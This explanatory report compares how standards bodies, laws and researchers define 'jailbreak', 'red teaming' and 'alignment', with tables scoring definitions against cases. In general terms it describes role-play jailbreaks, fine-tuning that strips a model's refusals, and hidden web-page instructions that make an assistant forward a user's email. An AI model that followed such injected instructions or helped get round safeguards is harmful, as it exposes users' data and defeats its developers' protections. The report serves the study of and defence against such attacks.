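# How labs, laws and standards bodies define "jailbreak", "red teaming" and "alignment"

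## Where do the three words come from, and who gets to define them?

AI companies, governments and researchers use the terms "jailbreak", "red teaming" and "alignment" when they make claims about the safety of AI systems. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Red teaming is testing that deliberately looks for a system's failures. Alignment is a looser term for how well a system's behaviour or goals fit some standard, such as what its user intends or what people value. All three words had other uses before they were applied to AI, and no single body has the authority to define any of them.

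Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot for its patients, and two companies each say that they red-teamed their model and that it resists jailbreaks. One paid an outside security firm to attack the finished product for a month. The other had two of its own engineers spend an afternoon running a list of known tricks against the model. Both companies' claims are true in some accepted sense of the words, so the hospital cannot tell from them which kind of testing it is paying for. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observed that companies often tout new AI products as tested by red teams, citing the launch page for OpenAI's video generator Sora, which featured the company's red teaming prominently. They also judged that what counts as AI red teaming "remains fuzzy".

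### Models and their safeguards

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This is enough for it to answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. The text a person sends it is the prompt. Without further training, a model may continue a request for a poison recipe much as it would a request for a soup recipe. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they show the model good answers or score its own answers, so that it becomes likely to decline certain requests. A reply that declines is a refusal. Many companies also run a filter, a separate program that checks the prompt or the answer and blocks what it recognises as dangerous. Safety training and filters are both safeguards.

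A tester can attack the model alone or the whole product, including its filters, and the choice changes the result. If the model writes a forbidden answer but a filter blocks it before the user sees it, a tester would be right to record a failure for the model and a success for the product's safeguards.

### Three borrowed words

"Jailbreak" first meant an escape from prison, and Dictionary.com dates the word to 1905–10, in America. iPhone owners gave it a second meaning in 2007. A Way with Words' *jailbreak* entry quotes a blog post of 8 October that year, which reported that developers had managed to "jailbreak" version 1.1.1 of the phone's software so that apps from outside Apple would run, "kind of". The word then came to mean removing any technical lock from any device, including tablets and e-readers, according to Computerwoche's *Top 5 Things the iPhone Has Given the World*. By April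 2023 it also meant getting round a chatbot's restrictions. Fortune (2023) reported that month on people who exchanged prompts for doing this, and described the new use as a homage to the old one.

*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) compares jailbreaking a phone, which gives its owner access to the file system and to unapproved apps, with jailbreaking a language model, which means "bypassing the predefined constraints and limitations imposed on these models". The two differ in how success can be measured. Jailbreaking a phone removes restrictions from the device itself, and the owner can check the result by trying to run an app that the phone used to block. A prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards doesn't change the model. It may work on one try and fail on the next, and somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it really is what the safeguards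 are meant to withhold.

"Red team" comes from war games, though accounts differ on whose. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues credit the US military with the term and say the red referred to the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates formal American use to as early as the 1960s. These accounts are compatible, since the phrase may be American even if the colour came from the Prussian game.

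"Red team" already had a broad meaning before the term reached AI. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, acknowledges that "there are different views about what constitutes a red team". The advisers chose a broad definition, in which a red team is any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions. Some of their examples played the enemy, like the Navy programme that from the early 1970s looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. Others argued the opposite case on paper, like the committee under Donald Rumsfeld that re-examined the intelligence agencies' data on ballistic missiles in 1998 and reached different conclusions. The definition also covered panels of senior outsiders who gave an independent opinion. The review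 includes attacks on computer systems as one setting for red teaming among several.

Computer security adopted the narrower sense of "red teaming", in which the team acts as an attacker. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency pioneered the use of red teams to test classified systems in the 1980s, and "tiger teams" did much the same work for other organisations in the following decade. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how people might misuse AI, recommended applying the practice to AI. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get language models to produce harmful content at DEF CON, a large hacker conference.

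A computer-security red team tries to get into a system, whereas an AI red team, as Gillespie and colleagues describe it, increasingly tries to provoke a model into answers that its developers do not want, such as hateful, biased or incorrect ones. Researchers now disagree about which earlier practice AI red teaming should follow. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that it is a specialised branch of computer-security red teaming and should borrow that field's mature methods. Majumdar and colleagues also want to learn from security practice, but they favour a meaning closer to the Defense Science Board's broad one, a critical-thinking exercise that starts before anyone builds the system and includes asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Both positions have a basis in the term's history, so the hospital cannot use that history to determine what a company owes it after using the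 term.

The idea of "alignment" came well before the word. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared learning machines to the enchanted broom in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns the boy who set it to work. He also described how a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

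The phrase "value alignment" was in print by 2002. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) started from what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of delegating a task to someone whose values differ from one's own, and treated a human user as the principal and a machine as the agent. The term caught on only after 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, both began to use it publicly, in slightly different senses. Russell explained on the essay site Edge that a machine can be superb at pursuing a goal and still make decisions that look stupid to an ordinary person, if the goal is "not well aligned with human values". His example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips, so it starts turning all the matter it can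 reach into paper clips.

The word has since come to cover much more than Wiener's factory. In *Alignment*, the linguist Mark Liberman (2025) reproduced a call for papers from the organisers of AAAI-26, a major AI conference, for a special track on the subject. The listed topics included modelling human preferences, government regulation, and systems that keep working when "a malicious actor is intentionally attempting to misuse" them. On that list, resistance to jailbreaks is part of alignment. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a jailbreak as circumventing the model's "alignment with moral guidelines", so what counts as a jailbreak under that wording depends on what alignment means.

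### Who writes the definitions

How much a definition binds anyone depends on the kind of document that contains it.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | What follows if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the EU AI Act | A legislature | Regulators or courts can impose fines or other penalties on those whom the law covers |
| Code of practice, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 | Independent experts, in a process that the European Commission runs | No penalty for staying out, but a provider must then show in some other way that it complies with the law behind the code |
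| Voluntary government guideline, such as those of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | A government agency | Nothing directly |
| Consensus standard, such as those of the international bodies ISO and IEC | Committees on which companies, governments and other interested parties sit | No legal penalty in itself, though a company may lose a certificate or a customer |
| Company policy | The company | A user who breaks it may lose an account; a company that departs from it answers mainly to customers and critics, and can rewrite it |
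| Research paper | Researchers, sometimes with reviewers | Criticism from other researchers, at most |

A contract or a law can make a voluntary definition binding. If a hospital's purchase contract requires red teaming as NIST defines it, the seller must do that kind of testing, even though the definition remains voluntary for everyone else. Legislators can do the same on a larger scale by referring to a standard in a law.

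A term can also lose its legal force. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress, requiring developers of high-risk models to share their red-team results with the federal government. Gillespie and colleagues note that red teaming was for a time part of the official language of assurance in the United States. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending the federal duty to report results under it, though the practice of red teaming continued.

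Official glossaries need continual work to keep a shared vocabulary usable. *CNSSI No. 4009*, the US Committee on National Security Systems' glossary for people who protect the government's most sensitive networks, states that a glossary stays useful only "in a continuous state of coordination", because terms fall out of use or change their meaning. When the committee revised the April 2010 edition, it changed a number of definitions to remove inconsistencies between professional communities, and it preferred wording that authoritative sources already used. NIST's *red team* entry reproduces the committee's 2022 definition, which concerns attacks on an organisation's security and does not mention a model's answers. NIST has also withdrawn an edition of its own *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* as out of date. A company's reference to "the NIST definition" of a word is therefore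 ambiguous unless it includes the document and year.

### Dictionary-style and operational definitions

Even a current definition from a respected source may be of little help in counting jailbreaks. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* describes a jailbreak as an attack in which users write prompts "designed to bypass the model's ethical safeguards". A newcomer can learn from this dictionary-style definition what sort of thing a jailbreak is, but two people using it to count jailbreaks in the same thousand conversations could get different totals. An operational definition removes most or all of the room for disagreement by specifying exactly what the tester does and counts.

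A tester might write 100 harmful requests and put each to a model in ten wordings, making 1,000 attempts. A judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether the attacker succeeded, marks an attempt as a success if the answer contains instructions that would work. If 40 attempts succeed, spread across 25 requests, the attack success rate is 4 per cent when the tester counts attempts and 25 per cent when the tester counts requests for which at least one wording worked. A more lenient judge, who accepts any answer other than a refusal, could raise both figures without any change in the model. All of these figures are compatible with the primer's sentence.

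Operational definitions are not always better. A rule that counts every answer without an apology as a jailbreak is perfectly repeatable, but it also counts many harmless, nonsensical answers. Legislators have a reason to prefer dictionary-style definitions, since a law has to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. A precise number can also mislead when it appears without the procedure behind it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses* credits the laboratory's team with a perfect record over two years, 35 information systems out of 35. That count combines systems that the team invaded with systems against which it devised a successful mock attack, so a reader who stops at the headline will wrongly picture 35 break-ins.

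For red teaming, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions that go some way towards an operational definition: what the team is testing, what the threat model is (who the imagined attacker is, with what access and what aim), which vulnerability the team is looking for, and by what criteria it will judge the exercise a success. If both companies answered these questions, the hospital would learn that one had professionals test the finished product, while the other tried old attacks on the bare model. It would then know that the companies were making different claims, though not which chatbot was safer.

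Alignment is harder to treat this way. A tester can count how often a system follows its instructions, but that count would not have revealed the problem with Wiener's bottle factory, which followed its instructions exactly. The instruction itself was wrong, and somebody could have learned that only by asking the owner what he wanted the bottles for.

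## What counts as a jailbreak?

Definitions of "jailbreak" share a central case, in which a cleverly worded prompt gets a chatbot to give an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. They differ on whether to include other cases, such as failed attempts, retrained models, and attacks in which the attacker never talks to the chatbot.

### The security catalogues

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". A direct prompting attack is one that the system's primary user carries out by sending it queries. Because the definition depends on intent, a failed attack still counts as a jailbreak.

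NIST's glossary has separate entries for attacks that its jailbreak entry leaves out. "Fine-tuning circumvention" means using fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, to remove the model's refusals. In "indirect prompt injection", an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. In "prompt extraction", a user tricks a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation.

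MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, uses a broader definition in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry describes adversaries who get a model to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviours or guardrails to obtain outputs it is meant to withhold. They may do this with prompts, by removing the model's safety mechanisms, or by changing its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can make these changes. MITRE counts the "uncensored" versions that people share on public sites such as Hugging Face as jailbroken models. Under this definition, a jailbreak can permanently alter a model, as jailbreaking an iPhone altered the phone.

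OWASP, a volunteer organisation best known for its ranked lists of software security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes it as the form in which an attacker's inputs cause the model to "disregard its safety protocols entirely". SC Media summarises OWASP's broader category, prompt injection, as any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026, with its risks mapped to the NIST and MITRE catalogues, among others, although NIST and MITRE use "jailbreak" to mean different things.

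### Definitions in research papers

Research surveys often define "jailbreak" in a single general phrase. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* defines it only in terms of prompts, which excludes fine-tuning, but the definition in *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* could include it.

Researchers who run experiments need a more precise definition. *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in relation to a prompt P that asks for restricted behaviour, meaning something the model's developers have trained it to refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic response to P. This definition adds two conditions that the security catalogues lack. The prompt must be modified, so P on its own is not a jailbreak, and the attacker must be seeking an answer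 to the original request. If the model responds to P′ with a poem about something else, the attack has failed even though the model did not refuse.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, turned jailbreaking into a search problem. The attacker sends a prompt P to the target model and receives a response R. A judge then looks at both and returns 1 if the model has been jailbroken and 0 if it has not. The attacker's task is to find a P for which

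Judge(P, R) = 1.

This search can run without human help, with one model proposing prompts and another acting as the judge. But the formula leaves the meaning of "jailbroken" entirely to the judge, so two teams using it with different judges can count different things.

### The dispute over prompt injection

The most persistent argument about the word "jailbreak" is about how it relates to "prompt injection", a term that dates from September 2022. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, explains in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. He often illustrates it with a translation app. The developer's prompt tells the model to translate the text that follows into French, and the app adds the user's text. If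 that text is an instruction to talk like a pirate instead, the model may follow it, because it receives the developer's words and the user's words as one continuous text. The user has then hijacked the app without obtaining anything that a safeguard was meant to withhold.

NIST blurred this distinction in the previous edition of its catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which is numbered 2023 but came out in January 2024. That edition described a direct prompt injection as text that a user injects to alter the model's behaviour. It said that a direct prompt injection used for abuse, such as producing propaganda, sexual content or malicious code, is also called a jailbreak.

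The glossary in that edition added to the confusion. It had one entry for "prompt injection", about getting a chatbot to perform unintended or unauthorised actions, and another for "prompt injections", about malicious instructions that cause a system "to generate text on a topic prohibited by the designers". The plural entry would work quite well as a definition of a successful jailbreak. The entry for "jailbreak" described an attack that uses prompt injection to get round the safety and moderation features that a model's creators gave it. It didn't specify direct prompt injection, although the main text did.

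Willison objected the same month in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short blog note named after NIST's report. He wrote that the report's section on direct prompt injection also covered jailbreaking, "which they misclassify as a subset of prompt injection". This classification was common. Sander Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, a post of 4 February on a site that teaches people to write prompts, admitted to having always thought of jailbreaking as a subset too. Another version of the post, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, recounts the online exchange that changed Schulhoff's mind. The researcher Riley Goodside had presented an attack that used invisible text. Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison explained how he separated the two terms.

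In March 2024, Willison distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection. He defined jailbreaking as the class of attacks that try to subvert the safety filters built into the models themselves. Prompt injection, in his definition, works by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by an application's developer. An attack that doesn't involve joining trusted and untrusted text is therefore not prompt injection by his test.

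Willison insisted on distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection mainly for a practical reason. He argued that jailbreaking mostly leads to embarrassing screenshots, and at worst to a model helping its user commit a crime, whereas prompt injection can harm a user who has done nothing wrong. If an AI assistant can read and send email, a stranger might email its owner an instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them. That instruction asks for no forbidden content, so a filter trained on jailbreaks could easily miss it. A company that bought such a filter as "prompt injection protection" would have a false sense of security. Willison's point about defences was sound, but models have become far more capable since he wrote, and the evidence he had then no longer supports his low estimate of the harm from jailbreaking.

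The older classification has some merit. Most chat products place a system prompt ahead of the user's text, so most jailbreaks typed into them also join untrusted text to trusted text. Willison conceded that the categories overlap a good deal. Some of a product's safety rules may exist only in its system prompt, such as the restrictions that ChatGPT's developers wrote into its instructions for the image generator DALL-E 3. A user who overrides those rules has performed a prompt injection, which most people would also call a jailbreak.

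Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, but each can occur without the other. Willison's example of a jailbreak without an injection was Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that resists many harmful requests even when it has no system prompt. Someone who persuades it to comply has jailbroken it, but hasn't combined their text with a developer's instructions. The pirate translation is an injection without a jailbreak. Jailbreaking is therefore a subset of prompt injection only if "prompt injection" is defined more broadly than Willison defined it.

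### What NIST changed in 2025

The March 2025 edition, which staff of the American and British government AI safety institutes helped write, reorganised the terms along much the same lines. NIST renamed the section on direct prompt injection "Direct Prompting Attacks" and made that the general category for anything a hostile user does with prompts. Within that category, NIST now defines a jailbreak by its purpose and direct prompt injection by its method, which is to exploit the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by "a higher-trust party such as the application designer". An attack can be either or both.

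NIST's new definition of prompt injection is close to Willison's, and both use the word "concatenation" for joining the two texts. It is unclear whether his objection had any influence. Vassilev and colleagues thank the people who commented on the draft but do not name them.

NIST made two other changes that affect the jailbreak entry. It replaced the goal "abuse", which it had described mainly through examples of bad content, with "misuse enablement", defined as circumventing technical restrictions that a system's owner has imposed. It also added the separate entry for fine-tuning circumvention. The 2024 glossary implied that fine-tuning was not a jailbreak, because no prompt injection is involved, but had no other name for it.

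The index at the front of the 2025 edition still lists "Prompt Injection" as the only attack under misuse, with the code number that the main text gives to direct prompting attacks as a whole. Someone who consulted only the index could conclude that NIST still regards a jailbreak as a prompt injection. "Jailbreak" also appears in a looser sense in a passage on poisoned training data, where a phrase that an attacker planted during training acts as a "universal jailbreak" when somebody later submits it. AI companies usually use "universal jailbreak" for a technique that works across many different requests, whether or not anyone has tampered with the training.

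OWASP still classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but no longer treats it as a synonym for direct prompt injection. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry did, and described direct prompt injection as a malicious user overwriting or revealing the system prompt. Under that wording, a person who got a chatbot to recite its instructions had jailbroken it. The prompt injection category has continued to grow. According to the security company Invicti, the 2026 edition discusses instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as well as injections that stay in a system's memory and affect later sessions.

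### Choices hidden in the wording

Definitions of "jailbreak" differ partly on whether an attempt counts or only a success. NIST's 2025 definition depends on what the attacker intends, and Willison's on what the attacker attempts. OWASP's requires the inputs to cause a result. MITRE's entry also seems to treat a jailbreak as a success, since it describes adversaries who "attempt a jailbreak" and what they can do with a model "once jailbroken". A tester who succeeded in 40 of 1,000 attempts would have logged up to 1,000 jailbreaks by NIST's definition and at most 40 by OWASP's. A company that reports "no jailbreaks" after a month of attacks is presumably using OWASP's definition, because by NIST's the report would mean that nobody had tried.

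OWASP's definition is also hard to apply because it requires the model to disregard its safety protocols "entirely". A trick may get a model to explain how to pick a lock while the model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. That model has disregarded one of its safety protocols. If "entirely" means all of them, very few jailbreaks would qualify, and OWASP probably did not intend to exclude the rest.

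Whether a definition is limited to prompts or includes any method matters most for models with open weights. If a developer showed that such a model withstands every known prompting trick, it could truthfully call the model resistant to jailbreaks as NIST defines them. A user with the weights could still fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which would be a jailbreak under MITRE's definition. NIST's narrower definition covers most of what patients could try if their hospital reaches a chatbot only through a company's website, but much less of what a government needs to know before a model's weights become public.

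Definitions also differ on whose restrictions count, since a single chatbot can have several sets. The company that trained the model teaches it to refuse certain requests, a business that builds a product on the model adds its own rules, and the terms of service may forbid things that the model will do. NIST's 2024 glossary refers to safety features that come from a model's creators. The 2025 edition refers to defences that "a model developer or deployer has created", where the deployer is whoever puts the model to use in a product. Suppose a bank limits its chatbot to questions about banking and a customer tricks it into writing a limerick. This is a jailbreak under the 2025 definition, because the customer has got round a restriction on the model's outputs, but not under the 2024 one, because the rule has nothing to do with safety. Willison would call it prompt injection, since the rule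 is in the bank's prompt.

Before he changed his mind, Schulhoff used a company's terms of service as the standard, which changes which cases count as jailbreaks. If the terms prohibit legal advice but the chatbot gives it to anyone who asks, a user who asks for it has broken the terms without circumventing any technical restriction.

NIST deliberately left the content of the restrictions open. Vassilev and colleagues observe that restrictions vary between models while the techniques for getting round them are often the same, so they classify the techniques without specifying which misuse a developer should prevent. This is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it means that the same prompt and answer can be a jailbreak of one company's model and ordinary use of another's, because the first company has stricter rules.

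Not every definition requires the output to be harmful. Willison mentions people who want models without safety filters so that they can ask how to "kill" all the Apache processes on a server. This is a routine question about stopping web software, but a badly tuned filter might mistake it for a violent one. A user who rewords the question to get past the refusal has circumvented a restriction on the model's outputs. That fits NIST's 2025 entry, which mentions misuse only as an example of why someone might do so. It probably isn't a jailbreak under MITRE's definition, which covers outputs that the model is intended to withhold, because no developer intended the model to withhold this answer.

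None of the three catalogues requires the answer to be useful, though a model might agree to help with a dangerous request and then give instructions that could never work. Wei and colleagues require the attacker to seek an on-topic response, which rules out answers that change the subject but not answers that are confidently wrong. Chao and colleagues let the judge decide whether an answer has to be useful.

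### Five cases

The following cases show how much depends on these choices.

- **Role-play:** a user gets content that a model has just refused to give, by presenting the request as part of a role-play.
- **Fine-tuning:** the owner of a downloaded copy of a model trains it further until it stops refusing.
- **Hidden instructions:** a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and concealed text on the page makes it forward the user's email to a stranger.
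- **Plain request:** a user asks for something harmful, with no trick, and the model simply answers.
- **Useless answer:** a trick gets past a model's refusal, but the instructions it gives are worthless.

"Open" means that the wording supports more than one answer.

| Definition | Role-play | Fine-tuning | Hidden instructions | Plain request | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2024 (Vassilev and colleagues) | Yes | No | Open | Open | Yes |
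| NIST, 2025 (Vassilev and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Open | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| OWASP, 2025 | Yes, unless "entirely" is strict | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Willison, March 2024 | Yes | Open | No | Open | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | Open | No | Yes |
| Chao and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, if the judge agrees | No | Open | Yes, if the judge agrees | Open |

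Willison's definition covers attacks on the filters built into a model and doesn't mention prompts, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning counts as a jailbreak. He was writing about text that people send to chatbots, and may not have had fine-tuning in mind.

The hidden instructions are clearly prompt injection under Willison's definition and indirect prompt injection under NIST's 2025 definition. Whether they count as a jailbreak under MITRE's entry depends on whether forwarding the email overrides a safety behaviour, though MITRE does list making an AI agent use its tools among the reasons for a jailbreak. The two research definitions don't distinguish between text from a user and text from a web page.

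A harder variant of this case is a web page that Willison described in May 2023. Its hidden text made Microsoft's Bing chatbot return to "Sydney", a persona that Microsoft had been trying to suppress. The instructions came from a web page, as in an indirect prompt injection, but visitors opened the page because they wanted to talk to Sydney, and the result was what a jailbreaker would want. NIST's 2025 glossary separates attacks by the user from attacks through outside material, and has no obvious place for a user who knowingly brings in somebody else's material. Willison's account can cover this case, since he accepts that people sometimes use prompt injection to jailbreak a model.

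The two research definitions disagree on whether a plain request can be a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues exclude it because nobody modified the prompt. Chao and colleagues' formula includes any prompt that produces a response the judge marks as jailbroken, and a plain request can do that. Under the other definitions, the answer depends on whether someone who merely asks is trying to circumvent a restriction, or has caused the model to ignore one.

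The number of jailbreaks can be a misleading measure of safety if only tricks are counted. A model that answers every harmful question when asked directly gives its users no reason to try a trick, so it could look safer than a model that usually refuses. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by also sending each harmful request unmodified, as a control.

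## What counts as red teaming?

At least three US government documents have defined AI red teaming since 2023, in partly the same words. The longest definition is in President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). NIST's 2024 guide to developing AI software securely, SP 800-218A, has a shorter one, which NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry reproduces. The third is in the glossary of NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks, AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues.

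| Element | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | NIST SP 800-218A (2024) | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "structured testing effort" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aim of finding "flaws and vulnerabilities" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A controlled environment | "Often" | "Often" | Not mentioned |
| Collaboration with AI developers | "Often" | "Often" | Not mentioned |
| Dedicated red teams | "Most often" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
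| Adversarial methods | Yes, as what dedicated teams use | Not mentioned | "Often" |
| Harmful or discriminatory outputs | Given as an example | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Unforeseen or undesirable behaviours | Given as an example | Not mentioned | Given as an example |
| Limitations of the system | Given as an example | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Risks from misuse | Given as an example | Not mentioned | Given as an example |

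SP 800-218A keeps the first sentence of the order's definition and drops the second, which mentions adversarial methods and dedicated teams and gives all the examples. Vassilev and colleagues keep the adversarial methods and two of the examples, but leave out the controlled environment and the collaboration with developers.

AI 100-2 still covers discriminatory outputs, although only the order mentions them by name. For example, a tester who finds that a recruitment model marks down women's applications has found an "undesirable" behaviour. The missing reference to developers probably matters more. Researchers who test a model without the company's help clearly fit AI 100-2's definition, whereas the order's "often" allows for them only as exceptions.

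The three texts qualify almost every restrictive phrase with "often" or "most often", so all they require is that somebody test an AI system in a structured way to find flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that most traditional definitions of red teaming involve imitating an attack on an organisation's security, whereas the definition in Biden's order isn't limited to security and doesn't necessarily require an attack. Under all three texts, an engineer who works through a list of 500 sums to see which ones a chatbot gets wrong has red-teamed it, and so have the two engineers in the hospital example, with their list of known tricks.

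The order has been revoked, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks it as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. NIST's AI 100-2, published two months after the revocation, still uses many of the order's phrases. NIST's older *red team* entry is also still in circulation, so a supplier who promises red teaming "as NIST defines it" could mean either a simulated break-in or the list of sums.

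### What testers did under the name

Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University called the order's definition "strikingly vague". It does not specify which risks red teaming should catch, who besides the developers should take part or how testers should report what they find. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, had acknowledged that the term was unclear.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer and colleagues, examines what companies and researchers did when they said they were red teaming. The team searched for reports and news stories about recent exercises and analysed six: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, DeepMind's tests of Gopher, Anthropic's tests of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers. They acknowledged that the six exercises are not a representative sample,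 because companies publish only part of what they do.

The exercises had different purposes. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for risks to national security, but broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common. Some of Microsoft's early work on Bing Chat was open-ended experimentation to learn what the underlying model could do, rather than to make it fail.

Testers also had different kinds of access to the models. Most sent prompts through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and could not see the model's inner workings. Some experts received versions without the safety guardrails. Teams that used one language model to attack another usually needed full access to the target's weights.

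The testers and the time they had varied just as much. Some organisers chose specialists in fields such as law, health care or national security, and others recruited crowdworkers, who spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two of the companies' efforts lasted six or seven months before release. Short sessions led some testers to keep returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce and leave harder kinds untested.

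All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made various fixes, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the fixes worked. Three of the exercises resulted in published examples of harmful behaviour. For one of these, on Claude 1, Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Complete costs were not published for any exercise, though Feffer and colleagues considered them fairly safe to disclose and useful to outside groups deciding whether they could afford their own test.

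The 104 papers were no more uniform. In 20 of them, people wrote and judged the prompts by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 described automatic searches that alter a prompt until it causes a failure, and 28 described attacks on one particular part of a system. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with risks people may disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks the researchers thought everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. Some of this variety arises because the researchers searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", since the techniques are similar. Their remark that all these approaches are called red teaming is therefore probably too strong.

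Later interview studies found that practitioners also disagree about what the term means. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming. Some of their counts leave out two trial interviews and cover only the other 15 people. Two employees of outsourcing firms saw themselves as stand-ins for malicious hackers. People at technology companies more often described their job as evaluating how a system and its users react.

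A risk-management expert in the same study compared red teaming to content moderation. He had received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce any of them. His testing was a structured search for undesirable behaviour, so it fits the US definitions, even though many people would call it a test of censorship.

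Timing and independence were recurring problems. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming just before public release. One recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the red team should let the defenders (the blue team) win. None of the three US texts requires testers to be independent, so an exercise under such pressure still counts as red teaming under their definitions.

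When choosing whom to interview, Ren and colleagues excluded two people who red-teamed AI systems in textile factories, because the failures there meant substandard cloth rather than harm to users. Biden's order would have counted their work as red teaming.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, studied people who work with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke failures. They identified 107 datasets and code repositories, invited 76 practitioners and interviewed 22. Twelve of the interviewees had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

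Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search. Because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, the tester looks for an efficient way to find many different failures, and measures success by how many attacks work and how varied they are. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content. Somebody labels in advance what counts as harmful, and success is measured by how well the results match the labels. Nineteen of the 22 concentrated on single prompts and answers rather than longer conversations.

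Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, only three came from industry, and the researchers excluded projects on security exploits. The split of 20 to two is therefore weak evidence of how companies or security professionals use the term.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also compared four widely used datasets and found a different idea of harm in each. One relies on human raters' preferences, and another counts anything that violates a model's safety constraints. A third ties harm to successful jailbreaks, and the fourth uses a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. A company that "red-teamed" its model could get quite different results depending on which dataset it used.

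### The dispute over scope

Some security researchers want red teaming to mean imitating a realistic attacker, which *From Firewalls to Frontiers* calls the practice's defining feature. The paper's main argument is that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the AI model or in the ordinary software around it. A team that tests only the model may spend weeks getting a chatbot to reveal information that a real attacker would find with a web search.

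Security red teams also follow practices that AI testers often lack. Before attacking an organisation, they agree rules of engagement with it that settle the scope, the threat model and the legal position. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on computer-security red teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement, scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities, while no security paper described a team exploiting an AI component.

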